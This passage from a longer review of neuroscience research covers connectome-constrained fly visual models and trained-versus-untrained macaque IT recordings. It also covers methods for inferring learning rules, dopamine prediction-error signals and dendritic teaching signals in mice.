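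Ebert and colleagues suspect that the pathways in the deep network mix properties of bipolar and amacrine cells. This is plausible because the network's only memory of the past is in its first-layer filters, which are fixed after training, and it has no synapses that weaken with use. If the retina relies on such a synapse, the network could only imitate the effect with a combination of filters, and the reduction would then find that combination instead of the synapse.

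### A fly network with measured wiring

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, decided in advance which neuron each unit stands for. A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons. Theirs covers 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways, repeated across 721 columns that each receive light from one point in the visual field. The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The voltage V of each neuron changes according to

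τ dV/dt = −V + V₀ + e + Σ α σ N f(V′)

where τ determines how quickly the neuron reacts, V₀ is its resting voltage, and e is the light input, which only the photoreceptors receive. The sum covers all the neurons that connect to it. For each of them, N is the number of synapses, σ is +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition, α is the strength of a single synapse, and f(V′) is the sending neuron's voltage, with negative values set to zero.

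Electron microscopy supplied N. The signs came mostly from gene-expression data for each cell type, with guesses for a minority of types. Nobody had measured τ, V₀ and α throughout the circuit, so Lappalainen and colleagues found them by training. All neurons of a type share one τ and one V₀, and all connections from one type to another share one α. A connection of ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell is therefore twice as strong as one of five. This sharing leaves 734 numbers to train, compared with more than two billion in an unrestricted network of the same size.

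The task was to estimate optic flow, the speed and direction in which each part of a picture moves, in clips from the animated film *Sintel*. A small decoder network computed the flow from the activity of 34 cell types at a single moment. The decoder had no access to earlier activity, so the simulated fly neurons had to detect the motion. The group trained 50 models this way, without recordings of neural activity, and compared their predictions with 26 earlier experimental studies.

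Experimenters had already established whether 32 of the cell types prefer light or dark. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the model that did best on the task was right for 30. The models also identified T4 and T5, the first cells in the pathway to respond selectively to the direction of motion. They correctly predicted that T4 responds to bright edges and T5 to dark ones, and that their main input cells are not selective for direction.

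The models' T4 mechanism also matched recordings. An edge moving in the preferred direction triggers fast excitation before it reaches the inputs that cause slower inhibition. An edge moving the other way reaches the inhibitory side first, so the delayed inhibition arrives with the excitation and cancels much of it. In the models, most of the difference between the two responses comes from the timing of inhibition from Mi4 cells.

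In a test with small flashes, the group of models that did best on the task wrongly predicted that light would excite Tm4 cells, which it inhibits. The models also made predictions that nobody had tested, for example that TmY3 cells detect motion independently of T4 and T5.

### How much the wiring added

An ordinary network trained on optic flow has no T4 cell, so we can't test how well it predicts T4. Lappalainen and colleagues instead removed information from their own model. When they kept all the wiring but set the trained quantities at random, the models still predicted preferences for light and dark accurately but predicted direction selectivity badly. Training on the task therefore contributed something that the wiring alone did not.

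The predictions also depended on how much of the wiring was built into the models. Models given only which cell types connect, and left to learn the rest from the task, predicted neural activity poorly. The signs of the connections were enough to recover preferences for light or dark. The connections between individual neurons were enough to recover direction selectivity, but predicting which direction a cell prefers also required the synapse counts.

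*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared the released fly models with ordinary convolutional networks trained on the same task and found that the fly models were no better. On the same clips, the ten highest-ranked fly models had an average error about 6% below that of a model that always answers "no motion", while ordinary networks with the same number of trained parameters were 9% below it. The fly models may have seen some of these clips in training, which would have helped them.

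Both kinds of network also reversed the direction of motion they signalled in some versions of an illusion that fools flies. Neither reproduced a second illusion, in which flies turn in response to a stationary pattern of gradients. Performing the task well or reproducing an illusion is therefore weak evidence that a network uses the fly's mechanism. The comparison can't isolate the effect of wiring, because the networks also differed in how they handle time and how long they trained. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) warns that this problem is common in research on brain-inspired networks.

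### Same wiring, different activity

The 50 fly models had the same wiring and were trained on the same task, but their T4c cells responded differently. Real T4c cells, one of the four subtypes of T4, prefer upward motion. The models fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion, or had no preference. Their average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The group that matched real T4c cells did best, but its error was less than half a percent lower than that of the group with the opposite preference.

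A synapse count doesn't determine a neuron's response. Suppose a neuron receives ten excitatory synapses from one cell and ten inhibitory synapses from another, and both cells have activity f(V′) = 1. If each excitatory synapse has a strength of 0.2 and each inhibitory one 0.1, the total input is 2 − 1 = +1. With the strengths swapped, the total is −1, which silences the neuron. An electron microscope image would look the same in both cases.

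The differences between the models were useful for choosing experiments. Models in which T4c preferred the wrong direction also reversed the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4. Measuring T4c's preferred direction is therefore enough to rule out the models that are wrong about Mi4 and Mi9.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied in general whether a network's wiring determines its activity. They compared a "teacher" network, which stands in for the brain, with a "student" that has the same wiring but different neuronal and synaptic properties, and found that the wiring is often not enough. According to the summary of a talk on this work in the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity, and the theory can suggest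 which neurons to record.

Lappalainen and colleagues were more optimistic about sparse circuits, where there are fewer connection strengths to find. They trained artificial networks to read handwritten digits, then trained copies that kept the same connections but had to relearn their strengths. The median correlation between corresponding neurons was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed and 0.38 when 80% did. When the copies also had rough estimates of the strengths, the median was above 0.9 at every density. But signals in these networks travel only forwards, whereas the fly's circuit and the networks that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied have loops.

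Lappalainen and colleagues also suggested using task error to choose between models, since the fly models that did better on the task had more realistic direction selectivity. Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, retrained the models under nominally identical conditions and found that choosing by task error doesn't work reliably. The group of models with the lowest error often failed to match the fly, and small changes in error could reorder the groups.

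Dhawan checked the preferred directions of all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in the 50 released models, 400 cases. Only 190 were within 45 degrees of the direction in real flies, compared with about 100 expected from random guessing. The ten highest-ranked models did better, with 51 out of 80. The original study concentrated on its ten best models, which partly explains why its results look stronger. The method can produce a good model of the fly, but anyone applying it to a circuit that physiologists have not studied would have trouble recognising which model is the good one.

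How much the exact wiring matters also depends on the question. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, simulated the wiring of a fly larva and found that the overall response depended mostly on the number and strength of neurons' connections. The exact wiring determined where the input went, confining activity to about a fifth of the core network, compared with two-thirds in randomised networks. Therianos did not test the simulation against recordings.

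In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026), the adult fly's wiring recognised shapes better than randomised wiring only when the randomised networks had a similar total length of wiring and a similar mix of short and long connections. Randomised networks without one of these limits did better. This suggests that the wiring reflects pressure to keep connections short as well as the demands of vision, so a task alone would not explain it.

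### Which parts of the models are real

The 3M test asks whether a model's variables correspond to parts of the mechanism, and whether the dependencies between them correspond to causal relations. For the fly model, one can go through the parts in turn:

| Part of the model | Counterpart in the fly | Source of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Cells of 64 identified types | Electron microscopy, with one standard column copied across the eye |
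| Connections and synapse counts | Synapses between those cells | Electron microscopy |
| Signs | Excitation and inhibition | Mostly gene expression, some guesses |
| Strength per synapse | A real property, but assumed equal across all synapses from one type to another | Training |
| Reaction speed and resting voltage | Real properties of each cell type | Training |
| Decoder | No identified cells | Training |

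The model therefore does well on the first half of the test, apart from the decoder. It also leaves out electrical synapses and the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. The review *Connectomes* describes such simulations as twins of the wiring in a single state, which is less than a twin of the living brain.

The second half is harder to pass. Each connection in the model corresponds to a physical one, but training sets its strength, and different strengths give different causal explanations. Dhawan silenced the output of T4 and T5 in all 50 models. Forty lost most or all of the motion responses he tested, eight kept about half, and two kept most of them. Some of the loss may come from the decoder, which reads T4 and T5 directly. Even so, the models predict different results for an experiment that could be done on a fly. They are better understood as 50 accounts of how a circuit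 with the same parts could work, and recordings are needed to choose between them.

The retina network meets less of the requirement. Its output stands for a recorded ganglion cell, and its first-layer filters resemble bipolar cells, but only in their responses, not in any measured connection. Each weight in the reduced model combines every route through the middle layer and changes with the stimulus, so it isn't the strength of a synapse. The strychnine experiment is the most direct test so far of the causal relations behind the omitted stimulus response, and its results contradicted the model, at least in mice.

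Coarser anatomy constrains a model even less. Shi, Tripp and colleagues (2022) built *MouseNet*, a network whose 22 regions match areas and layers of the mouse visual system, with realistic numbers of neurons and densities of connections. Its units do not correspond to particular neurons. Its activity resembled recordings from the mouse about as closely as that of a standard network without these constraints, and beyond a certain point, further training on photographs did not improve the resemblance.

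### Training as a search for parameters

The fly and retina models both used backpropagation to estimate values that nobody could measure. Neither study claims that the animal acquired its synapses this way. In the fly model, synapse counts stayed fixed during training, and each update to a connection's strength changed that type of connection in all 721 columns at once. The retina network learned from the difference between its output and the recorded firing of ganglion cells, an error signal that a retina could not receive.

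Ebert and colleagues fitted the time constants and connection weights of their mouse retina model with an evolutionary algorithm, and chose the properties of the weakening synapse by hand. Nobody would take either method as a theory of how the retina develops. Similarly, any method that found the same 734 parameter values would give the same fly model, with the same predictions.

The fly model's success is therefore evidence that the circuit is suited to detecting motion, but not evidence about whether evolution, development or experience made it so.

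## Recordings of visual cortex in trained and untrained monkeys

Comparing animals that have learned a task with animals that have not can show what experience does to a circuit. Lynn Sörensen, James DiCarlo and Kohitij Kar did this for object recognition in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (*Nature Communications*, July 2026). They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of trained and untrained monkeys, trained artificial networks on the same pictures, and checked whether the networks had changed in the way the monkeys' brains had. The study applies the optimisation framework to learning itself by comparing changes rather than finished systems.

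### Does IT change at all?

A monkey may be able to learn to tell elephants from bears without changes in IT. Even in untrained monkeys, a weighted sum of IT responses is enough to distinguish many objects, so the animal could learn by changing how later areas, such as the prefrontal cortex, use those responses. Leaving IT unchanged would also avoid disrupting the monkey's other visual abilities, a point DiCarlo makes in the McGovern Institute's *How visual learning happens in the brain* (2026).

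In earlier experiments, some researchers found that IT neurons became more selective for the objects used in training, while others found little or no change. Most had recorded from few electrodes in few animals. Sörensen and colleagues set out three hypotheses. IT might not change, with all the learning happening downstream. It might change moderately, with most of the learning happening elsewhere. Or it might change as much as the animal's behaviour does, which would make it the main site of learning.

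Three macaques learned to recognise eight objects: a bear, an elephant, a face, an apple, a car, a dog, a chair and a plane. On each trial, a monkey saw a picture of one object for a tenth of a second, then two objects side by side, and had to touch the one it had just seen. It got a drink if it chose correctly and had to wait three seconds if it didn't. The researchers rendered the objects at random positions, sizes and angles on unrelated backgrounds. The monkeys had already learned the task with other pictures, so they only had to learn the objects.

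The monkeys' average performance rose from a d′ of 0.50 to 2.82. This measure is the z-score of the hit rate (how often a monkey chooses the elephant when the picture shows one) minus the z-score of the false alarm rate (how often it chooses the elephant when the picture shows something else). A hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40% give a d′ of about 0.5, while rates of 92% and 8% give about 2.8. One monkey needed 27,034 trials over 44 days and another 17,808 over 12 days. The researchers have no training records for the third.

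Three other macaques learned only to keep their eyes on a dot. Both groups then passively viewed pictures of the eight objects while electrode arrays recorded from IT. The trained monkeys did this six to eight months after their training ended. The researchers made no recordings during learning, so the experiment measured only the lasting effects of training. To compare the groups fairly, they randomly drew 159 recording sites from each group, with the same number from every monkey, matched the sites for reliability, and repeated the draw 1,000 times.

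### What differed in the trained monkeys

| Measure of IT responses | Untrained | Trained | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median selectivity of single sites | 0.029 | 0.048 | 63% |
| Object structure across the population | 0.079 | 0.112 | 41% |
| Accuracy of a decoder reading the population (d′) | 2.70 | 3.31 | 23% |

The selectivity of a site is

S = (D − W) / (D + W)

where D is the average difference between its responses to pictures of different objects, and W is the average difference between its responses to pictures of the same object. Suppose W is 10 spikes per second. An index of 0.029 then means that D is about 10.6, and an index of 0.048 means that it is 11. The increase of 63% is therefore large only relative to a very small starting value. Object position, size and background still affected a typical site nearly as much as the object's identity did.

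The object structure measure comes from similarity analysis. It is higher when pictures of the same object produce more similar patterns of activity than pictures of different objects do. The decoder uses weighted sums of the activity at all the sites to identify the object.

The decoder could match the trained monkeys' own performance even when it read the IT of untrained monkeys, but it needed 142 sites, compared with 73 in trained monkeys. (The paper gives these two numbers the other way round, which contradicts the conclusion it draws from them.) Training therefore seems to have made existing information easier to use.

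These results count against both the hypothesis that IT does not change and the hypothesis that it changes as much as behaviour, since the decoder's d′ rose by 0.6 and the monkeys' rose by 2.3 during training. The comparison is uneven because the researchers trained the decoder on labelled responses, even in untrained monkeys, while the monkeys still had to learn how to use IT's responses. But this also supports the conclusion that most of the learning took place after IT.

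Sörensen and colleagues also tested whether training had improved IT for objects in general. With ten new objects, such as a pineapple and a trout, the decoder gained 0.18 in d′, which was not statistically significant. With the trained objects, it gained 0.69 in the same animals. But the test had only one monkey per group, and the 95% confidence interval for the new objects ran from −0.12 to 0.47, so a fairly large general benefit is still possible.

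The bigger weakness is that the researchers compared different animals instead of recording from the same ones before and after training. They chose this design because electrodes drift over months, which makes it hard to tell learning from unstable recordings. Six monkeys can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so if training had no effect, the actual division would still produce the largest gain one time in 20. The researchers report probabilities between 0.002 and 0.041, but values below 0.05 must depend partly on resampling the recording sites within each animal, which is no substitute for more animals. The decoding gain was fairly consistent from monkey to monkey, which helps. Experimenters who recorded from IT in the same monkeys before and after category training also found that more neurons became selective for the categories.

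Seeing the objects repeatedly, without any reward, might also have changed IT. Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, modelled how single IT neurons change with unsupervised visual experience, and used the model to predict changes in how well people recognised objects. The untrained monkeys in the 2026 experiment also saw the eight objects thousands of times during the recordings, which makes exposure a less likely explanation, but the researchers did not match the two groups' exposure.

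### Training networks on the monkeys' pictures

To test whether optimisation would produce changes of this size, Sörensen and colleagues started with 13 networks already trained on large collections of photographs. These stood in for an adult monkey, whose visual system had already been shaped by evolution and early life. For each network, they found the layer that best predicted IT activity in the untrained monkeys and calculated how many of its units together carried as much information about the objects as one recording site. Two networks could not reach the untrained monkeys' level, which left 11.

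They then fine-tuned these networks, meaning that they continued the training, on the 800 pictures from the monkeys' training. All the weights could change. They used three procedures:

- In standard fine-tuning, the network got a new output layer with random weights, and every layer learned at once.
- In step-wise fine-tuning, the output layer learned first and the rest of the network followed, to imitate a fast phase of learning and then a slow one.
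- In binary-choice training, the network got feedback only about the right object and one randomly chosen wrong one, much as the monkeys did.

The researchers ran each combination of network and procedure 20 times with different settings, such as the learning rate, which produced 660 networks. Of these, 208 recognised the test pictures about as well as the trained monkeys. The researchers compared each of these 208 networks with its starting state on the three measures from the recordings. About 80% matched the monkeys' increase in selectivity, 61% matched the increase in object structure, and 36% matched the increase in decoding accuracy, while 59 networks matched all three increases.

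A network counted as a match if its percentage change fell inside the 95% confidence interval of the monkeys' change. These intervals are wide. Dividing their ends by the untrained monkeys' averages gives roughly 28% to 100% for selectivity, 19% to 63% for object structure and 15% to 30% for decoding. Decoding, which has the narrowest interval, had the fewest matches. Noisier recordings would have let more networks match, so the count of 59 depends partly on how precise the recordings were.

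In a control analysis of one architecture, however, layers earlier or later than the IT layer matched the monkeys less well on selectivity and decoding. The responses to all pictures of one object can be thought of as a cloud of points. During training, these clouds stayed about the same size in the 59 networks but grew in networks with poorer matches. Moving the clouds further apart can make a network more selective, but that alone was not enough to reproduce the changes in IT.

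### Which learning algorithms were in the comparison

Sörensen and colleagues write of "various learning algorithms", and those in the main comparison are the three fine-tuning procedures. All three use gradient descent, so the comparison does not test it against other kinds of algorithm. The procedures differ in the order of learning and the amount of feedback.

All three training methods produced matching networks in similar proportions. The starting network mattered somewhat more, since networks with connections that skip layers matched more often than older designs without them. The researchers had expected networks that first learned without labels to do better, because monkeys grow up without anyone naming objects for them, but this made no consistent difference. Binary-choice training gave the feedback most like the monkeys', but surprisingly, networks trained this way made mistakes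 on individual pictures that were less like the monkeys' than those of networks trained with the other two methods.

The comparison does not include networks trained with random feedback, predictive coding or reward-based perturbation, so nobody knows whether they would have matched IT less often. The results show that gradient descent is sufficient to reproduce the changes, but they do not show that the brain uses something close to it.

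### Two predictions about other changes in IT

The researchers selected the 59 networks for matching changes related to object identity, then tested them on changes not used in the selection.

The monkeys were rewarded only for identifying objects, but training might also have changed what IT represents about an object's position, size or angle. In the networks that best matched IT, training made position, size and distance from the centre of the picture easier to decode, but had little effect on rotation. The recordings showed the same pattern. In trained monkeys, decoding improved by about 21% for horizontal and vertical position, 34% for distance from the centre and 50% for size. None of the three measures of rotation changed significantly.

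The other prediction was about which pictures are hard to recognise. For each picture, the researchers compared how well the decoder recognised the object from IT with how well the trained monkeys recognised it. The correlation, corrected for noise, was 0.43 for IT in untrained monkeys and 0.56 for IT in trained monkeys. The 59 networks predicted an increase of about the right size, while networks that had matched none of the original measures predicted no increase.

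These tests make it less likely that the 59 networks matched IT by accident. But the new measurements came from the same monkeys, and mostly from the same recordings, so the networks have not yet predicted anything about a new animal. If some networks changed too little during training and others too much, choosing those with the right amount of change on one measure would tend to select the right amount on others, which may be why the 59 did well. How closely a network matched IT explained only about a fifth of the variation between networks in the predictions for position and size.

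### What gradient descent explains here

The changes in IT make sense if IT is an intermediate stage in a system that improves as a whole. When a network learns a new task by gradient descent, the changes spread over many layers. According to the McGovern Institute, most of the changes that let the networks learn occurred outside the IT layer. On this account, nothing special about IT limits its plasticity, and how much it changes depends on the task, what IT could already do, and how good the animal becomes.

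This could also explain why earlier experiments disagreed, since they used very different pictures and tasks. Sörensen and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. An experimenter could train monkeys on two sets of objects, one that untrained IT separates well and one that it separates badly, and use the networks to predict the change for each set before recording. That would be a much harder test than matching a change that had already been measured.

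The study is fairly successful as a normative explanation. The researchers acknowledge that the brain works under tighter constraints than gradient descent does, but suggest that these may make little difference to IT responses and behaviour. If so, gradient descent can predict the effects of training even if the brain uses another rule, but we cannot tell from the recordings which rule the brain uses.

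The results are not a mechanistic explanation of learning, because they do not show which synapses changed or what signal changed them. A change in IT responses could come from changes to synapses outside IT, because IT receives input from earlier visual areas and feedback from later ones.

### Could recordings reveal the learning rule?

Researchers know which learning rule trained an artificial network, so they can test whether it can be identified from recordings. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables*, Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues (2020) trained 1,056 networks on three image tasks and one sound task, using four learning rules. Two were versions of gradient descent with backpropagation that set the size of each step differently. The third was random feedback. The fourth, information alignment, gives each layer separate feedback weights and adjusts them with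 a local rule until they resemble the forward weights.

They collected summary statistics from every layer as the networks trained, such as the average and spread of its weights or of its units' activity, and then trained a classifier to predict the learning rule from these statistics. The best classifier rarely made mistakes, even on architectures that were not in its training data, and when it did, it tended to confuse the two versions of backpropagation. It did worse when it was trained on networks that had learned with labels and tested on networks that had learned without them.

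They also simulated the limits of real experiments. Measurements spread across the whole of learning were much more useful than the same number taken close together. Synaptic strengths were a good guide to the learning rule when the measurements were nearly perfect, but not when there was even a little noise. Noise affected activity less, and a few hundred units were enough to distinguish random feedback from information alignment. By these standards, the macaque study recorded from enough sites but at too few times, because it has only one measurement after learning and one before, which comes from other animals.

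Recordings from adult monkeys that have finished learning seem to be of little use for identifying the learning rule. Kunin, Nayebi and colleagues (2020), in *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry*, had already compared several rules that do not require matched forward and backward weights. Some classified photographs almost as accurately as backpropagation. The best local rule reached 67.9%, against 70.1% for backpropagation. Nayebi and colleagues report that the average responses of adult macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex could not distinguish many classes of rule, even when all the networks had the same architecture.

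Later comparisons are also inconclusive. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained small networks with four learning rules and compared them with fMRI recordings of three people looking at 720 pictures. In an object-selective area called LOC, three of the four rules did better than no training, but the four did not differ significantly from each other. In IT, the rules could not be distinguished from each other or from no training, but the recordings were so unreliable that a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Leutenegger has since reported that the result in the title, which concerns V1, depends on choices in the analysis.

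*Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026) does report a difference between learning rules. Its method sends the output error directly to each layer, through small networks that learn to shape the feedback. At high accuracy, networks trained this way matched recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys making decisions more closely than networks trained with backpropagation did. Such evidence could favour one rule over another, but this result rests on one set of recordings and an average of three training runs.

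### Choosing an experiment that separates the rules

*Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (Portes, Schmid and Murray, 2022) points out that a classifier like the one from 2020 needs examples with known learning rules, but nobody knows the learning rule of any brain. The classifier would also assign a brain to one of its four categories even if the brain used a fifth rule.

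They propose an experiment in which the rules make different predictions. In a brain-machine interface, electrodes record neurons in a monkey's motor cortex, and a decoder chosen by the experimenter turns their activity into cursor movement. The experimenter therefore knows exactly how each recorded neuron affects the cursor and can change the decoder overnight or within a session.

To send each neuron an error, a supervised rule needs an estimate of how that neuron affects the cursor. This estimate will be partly wrong after the decoder changes. A reward rule that tries out random changes needs no such estimate, and it follows the true gradient on average.

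Suppose there are two neurons and the new decoder uses only the first, so the best direction of change is (1, 0). If the brain's estimate of that direction is (0.6, 0.8), a supervised rule will push the activity along the estimate, 53 degrees from the best direction. A reward rule will push it along (1, 0) on average. Both rules improve the monkey's control of the cursor, but the second neuron changes a lot under the supervised rule and hardly at all under the reward rule.

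Portes and colleagues tested the idea on simulated recurrent networks. They first trained each network with one decoder, then switched to another and trained it again with one of the two rules. They used the network's activity before and after this second training to estimate how its dynamics had changed, and compared the result with the change expected under each rule. This correctly identified the rule, using only quantities that an experimenter could plausibly measure or estimate.

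The method assumes that learning changes only the connections within the recorded area, and that a supervised rule is biased but a reward rule isn't. These assumptions may fail in an animal. If the random changes are larger in some directions, the reward rule's changes will also be biased towards those directions, so the experimenter has to measure the noise and correct for it.

### Fitting rules to data

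Another approach is to write a learning rule with adjustable parameters and fit them to data. *A framework for studying synaptic plasticity with neural spike train data* (2014) did this to distinguish between variants of a rule in which the change in a synapse depends on the order of spikes in the two cells. A year later, according to Nayebi and colleagues, Lim and others inferred a Hebbian rule from the firing of macaque IT neurons in response to new and familiar pictures. Because they assumed the rule was Hebbian, their result could not show whether another kind would have fitted better. *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules* presents a more flexible version of this approach, which can fit either neural recordings or behaviour.

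Different learning rules can fit the same behaviour equally well. *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* fits rules to individual mice as they learn a task from scratch. Some of these rules directly adjust the tendency to make each choice, and others first learn how much reward to expect from each choice. Both kinds can describe the same pattern of choices at any moment, so they differ only in how that pattern changes from trial to trial. On that basis, simple versions of the first kind fitted the mice better. The mice also differed considerably, so a rule fitted to a group average might not describe any individual mouse.

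Even a perfect fit to neural activity may not identify the learning rule. *Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules* describes a search for rules that would reproduce the statistics of activity in a simulated network that learned by Oja's rule. The search found several rules that produced activity statistically indistinguishable from the original, although the synapses changed in substantially different ways. An experimenter who recorded only the activity could not have told these rules apart. Measuring the synapses might have distinguished them, but in simulations by Nayebi and colleagues, synaptic strengths were the measurements most vulnerable to noise.

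## Experiments on teaching signals and synapses during learning

If different learning rules can produce the same activity, experimenters have to look for the signal that directs synaptic change, or measure the change itself. The best-known candidate signal is dopamine, a chemical that midbrain cells release across large parts of the brain.

### Dopamine as a shared error signal

Wolfram Schultz and others recorded single dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of fruit juice. In one task, a light came on and the monkey had to touch a lever to get the juice. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped well below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

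Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explained these recordings with temporal-difference learning, a method that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had introduced in the early 1980s. The learner keeps an estimate V(t) of the reward still to come and calculates an error at every moment:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error δ is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse. If the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1, the errors are:

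| Moment | Before learning | After learning, juice arrives | After learning, no juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Juice is due | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The dopamine neurons showed the same pattern of bursts, silence and dips. In the model, the connections that carry information about the light change in proportion to δ, so learning stops when the prediction is right.

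This also explains the effect psychologists call blocking. Suppose a rat learns that a light comes before food, and the experimenter then adds a sound alongside the light. The rat's behaviour shows that it still expects food after the light but has learned nothing from the sound. A rule that strengthened any connection active at the right time would link the sound to the food, but a rule driven by δ would not, because the light already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from.

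The model also made new predictions. If a light is followed by a second light and then juice, a trained monkey's dopamine neurons should respond only to the first light. If the experimenter then leaves out the second light, their activity should dip at the time it would have appeared.

The weakest part of the model is how it keeps time. It gives the light a separate adjustable connection for every moment after the light comes on, and Schultz and colleagues acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do this. The model also fits one effect of changing the juice's timing badly, although they counted these effects among its successes. When the juice came half a second early, the neurons responded to it, and their firing did not dip at the usual time. According to the formula, it should have dipped, because the model still predicted juice at that moment.

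A more general limit is that dopamine neurons respond much alike. In most of the experiments, 55% to 80% of them showed the same response, and they did not distinguish a piece of apple from a drop of juice. Their output is therefore close to a single number sent to many brain areas at once. Schultz and colleagues warned that an animal learning only from this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty, and they thought the signal might be enough only when an animal has few choices.

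A shared number also cannot distinguish neurons that help from neurons that hinder. Suppose success depends on neuron A's activity minus neuron B's. On one trial, A happens to fire two more spikes than usual and B one more. The result is better than expected, so a shared signal that reinforces recent activity strengthens both neurons, although B made the result worse. Over many trials the mistake averages out, because B's activity tends to be low when the animal does well, but as with other perturbation methods, the averaging becomes very slow in a large network.

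### Giving each neuron a known role

Learning would be faster if each neuron received its own error signal. Such signals are hard to look for because nobody knows which neurons should become more active for an animal to improve. Valerio Francioni, who worked in Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT, compares the problem to learning the piano. An experimenter could find brain changes that accompany better playing and still not know which neurons to change to improve someone's playing.

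Harnett's group avoided the problem by deciding how the neurons would affect the mouse's reward. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the researchers connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's brain to a display the mouse could see. The mouse got a sugary reward when some of these neurons became more active and the others less active. Mice occasionally succeeded by chance, and within a week they had learned to get more rewards by activating the right neurons and keeping the others quiet. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026.

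Each day as the mice learned, Francioni used a microscope to record fluorescent signals of activity in the neurons' cell bodies and in their dendrites, where theorists expect feedback to arrive. The dendrites of the two groups of neurons received opposite signals during learning. When the researchers suppressed these signals in the dendrites, the mice failed to learn the task. Harnett calls this the first biological evidence that the cortex learns from neuron-specific signals.

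Fixing the neurons' roles was the key step because it let the researchers work out in advance the correct teaching signal for each neuron. If the score is the total activity of one group minus that of the other, the gradient of the score with respect to activity is +1 for every neuron in the first group and −1 for every neuron in the second. In natural behaviour, an experimenter could see that two neurons received different signals but could not tell whether either signal was correct.

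Reward, arousal and the mouse's movements change activity across the cortex, but they don't depend on which group an experimenter assigned a neuron to, so a signal that differs systematically between the groups is hard to explain as one broadcast to all neurons. The behaviour alone could not have provided this evidence, because a shared reward signal can also teach two groups to change in opposite directions, given enough trials.

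The recordings therefore favour theories with a separate error for each neuron over theories in which reward chemicals alone drive learning. They do not show which of the many theories with separate errors is right.

A gradient has a size as well as a sign. If one neuron moved the display three times as much as another, its gradient would be three times as large. Opposite signals in two groups of neurons show only that the signs match those of a gradient. To test whether the sizes match too, an experimenter could give the neurons in one group different amounts of influence and check whether their dendritic signals change in proportion.

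Researchers also don't know how the brain computes the signal. The link between the neurons and the display was new, so evolution could not have prepared feedback connections for it. The brain had to learn each neuron's role from experience, which it could have done by tracking which neurons tended to be active when things went well. In that case, something like trial and error would produce the neuron-specific signal, which the brain would then use to learn faster. Alternatively, the visual feedback could have reached the neurons through connections that already suited the task.

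Finally, the researchers recorded activity, not the strength of synapses. The dendritic signals may direct plasticity in those neurons, or they may drive the neurons' activity in the right direction while the lasting change takes place elsewhere. Learning failed when the signals were suppressed, which shows that activity in the dendrites matters. This is weaker evidence that the signals carry instructions, because interfering with a dendrite can also change how a neuron responds to its ordinary input. Supplying the signal artificially would be a stronger test of whether they do.

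### Dendrites when a mouse corrects itself

Evidence from the frontal cortex supports the idea that dendrites carry information of their own, but that information does not look like a simple error. Researchers trained 22 mice to lick a left or right spout depending on the pitch of a tone. They then moved both spouts one millimetre to the right, so the left spout partly blocked the tongue's old path to the right one. After the move, the median share of "right"-tone trials in which mice aimed right but hit the left spout rose from 6% to 42%.

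The researchers imaged the outer dendrites and the cell bodies of the same kind of neuron, mostly on alternate days. After a miss, a small share of the dendrites became strongly active when the mouse tried again for the correct spout, and were much quieter when it gave up or licked the wrong one. The cell bodies responded most when the mouse had licked the correct spout from the start.

The first lick failed and went unrewarded whether or not the mouse then corrected itself, so a dendrite that signalled only the error should have been equally active in both cases. The activity also peaked about 200 milliseconds after the average time of the second contact, which suggests that it did not cause the correction. The activity could mark which action the mouse should have made and so help the neurons responsible to change, but the researchers did not manipulate it, so they could not tell whether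 it affected learning.

This is hard to reconcile with the simplest dendritic theory, in which the error is the feedback that inhibition fails to cancel. If that were right, an uncorrected mistake should also leave a signal. A defender of the theory could answer that a mouse that gives up may not have registered what went wrong, in which case its brain would have no error to send. The images also did not show which dendrite belonged to which cell body, so they allow comparison only between the population of dendrites and the population of cell bodies.

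### Measuring connections before and after learning

Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, also used a brain-computer interface and came closer to measuring synapses. In ten mice, the activity of one neuron in the motor cortex moved a spout towards the mouse, which could drink if the spout arrived within ten seconds. The researchers chose a different neuron every day.

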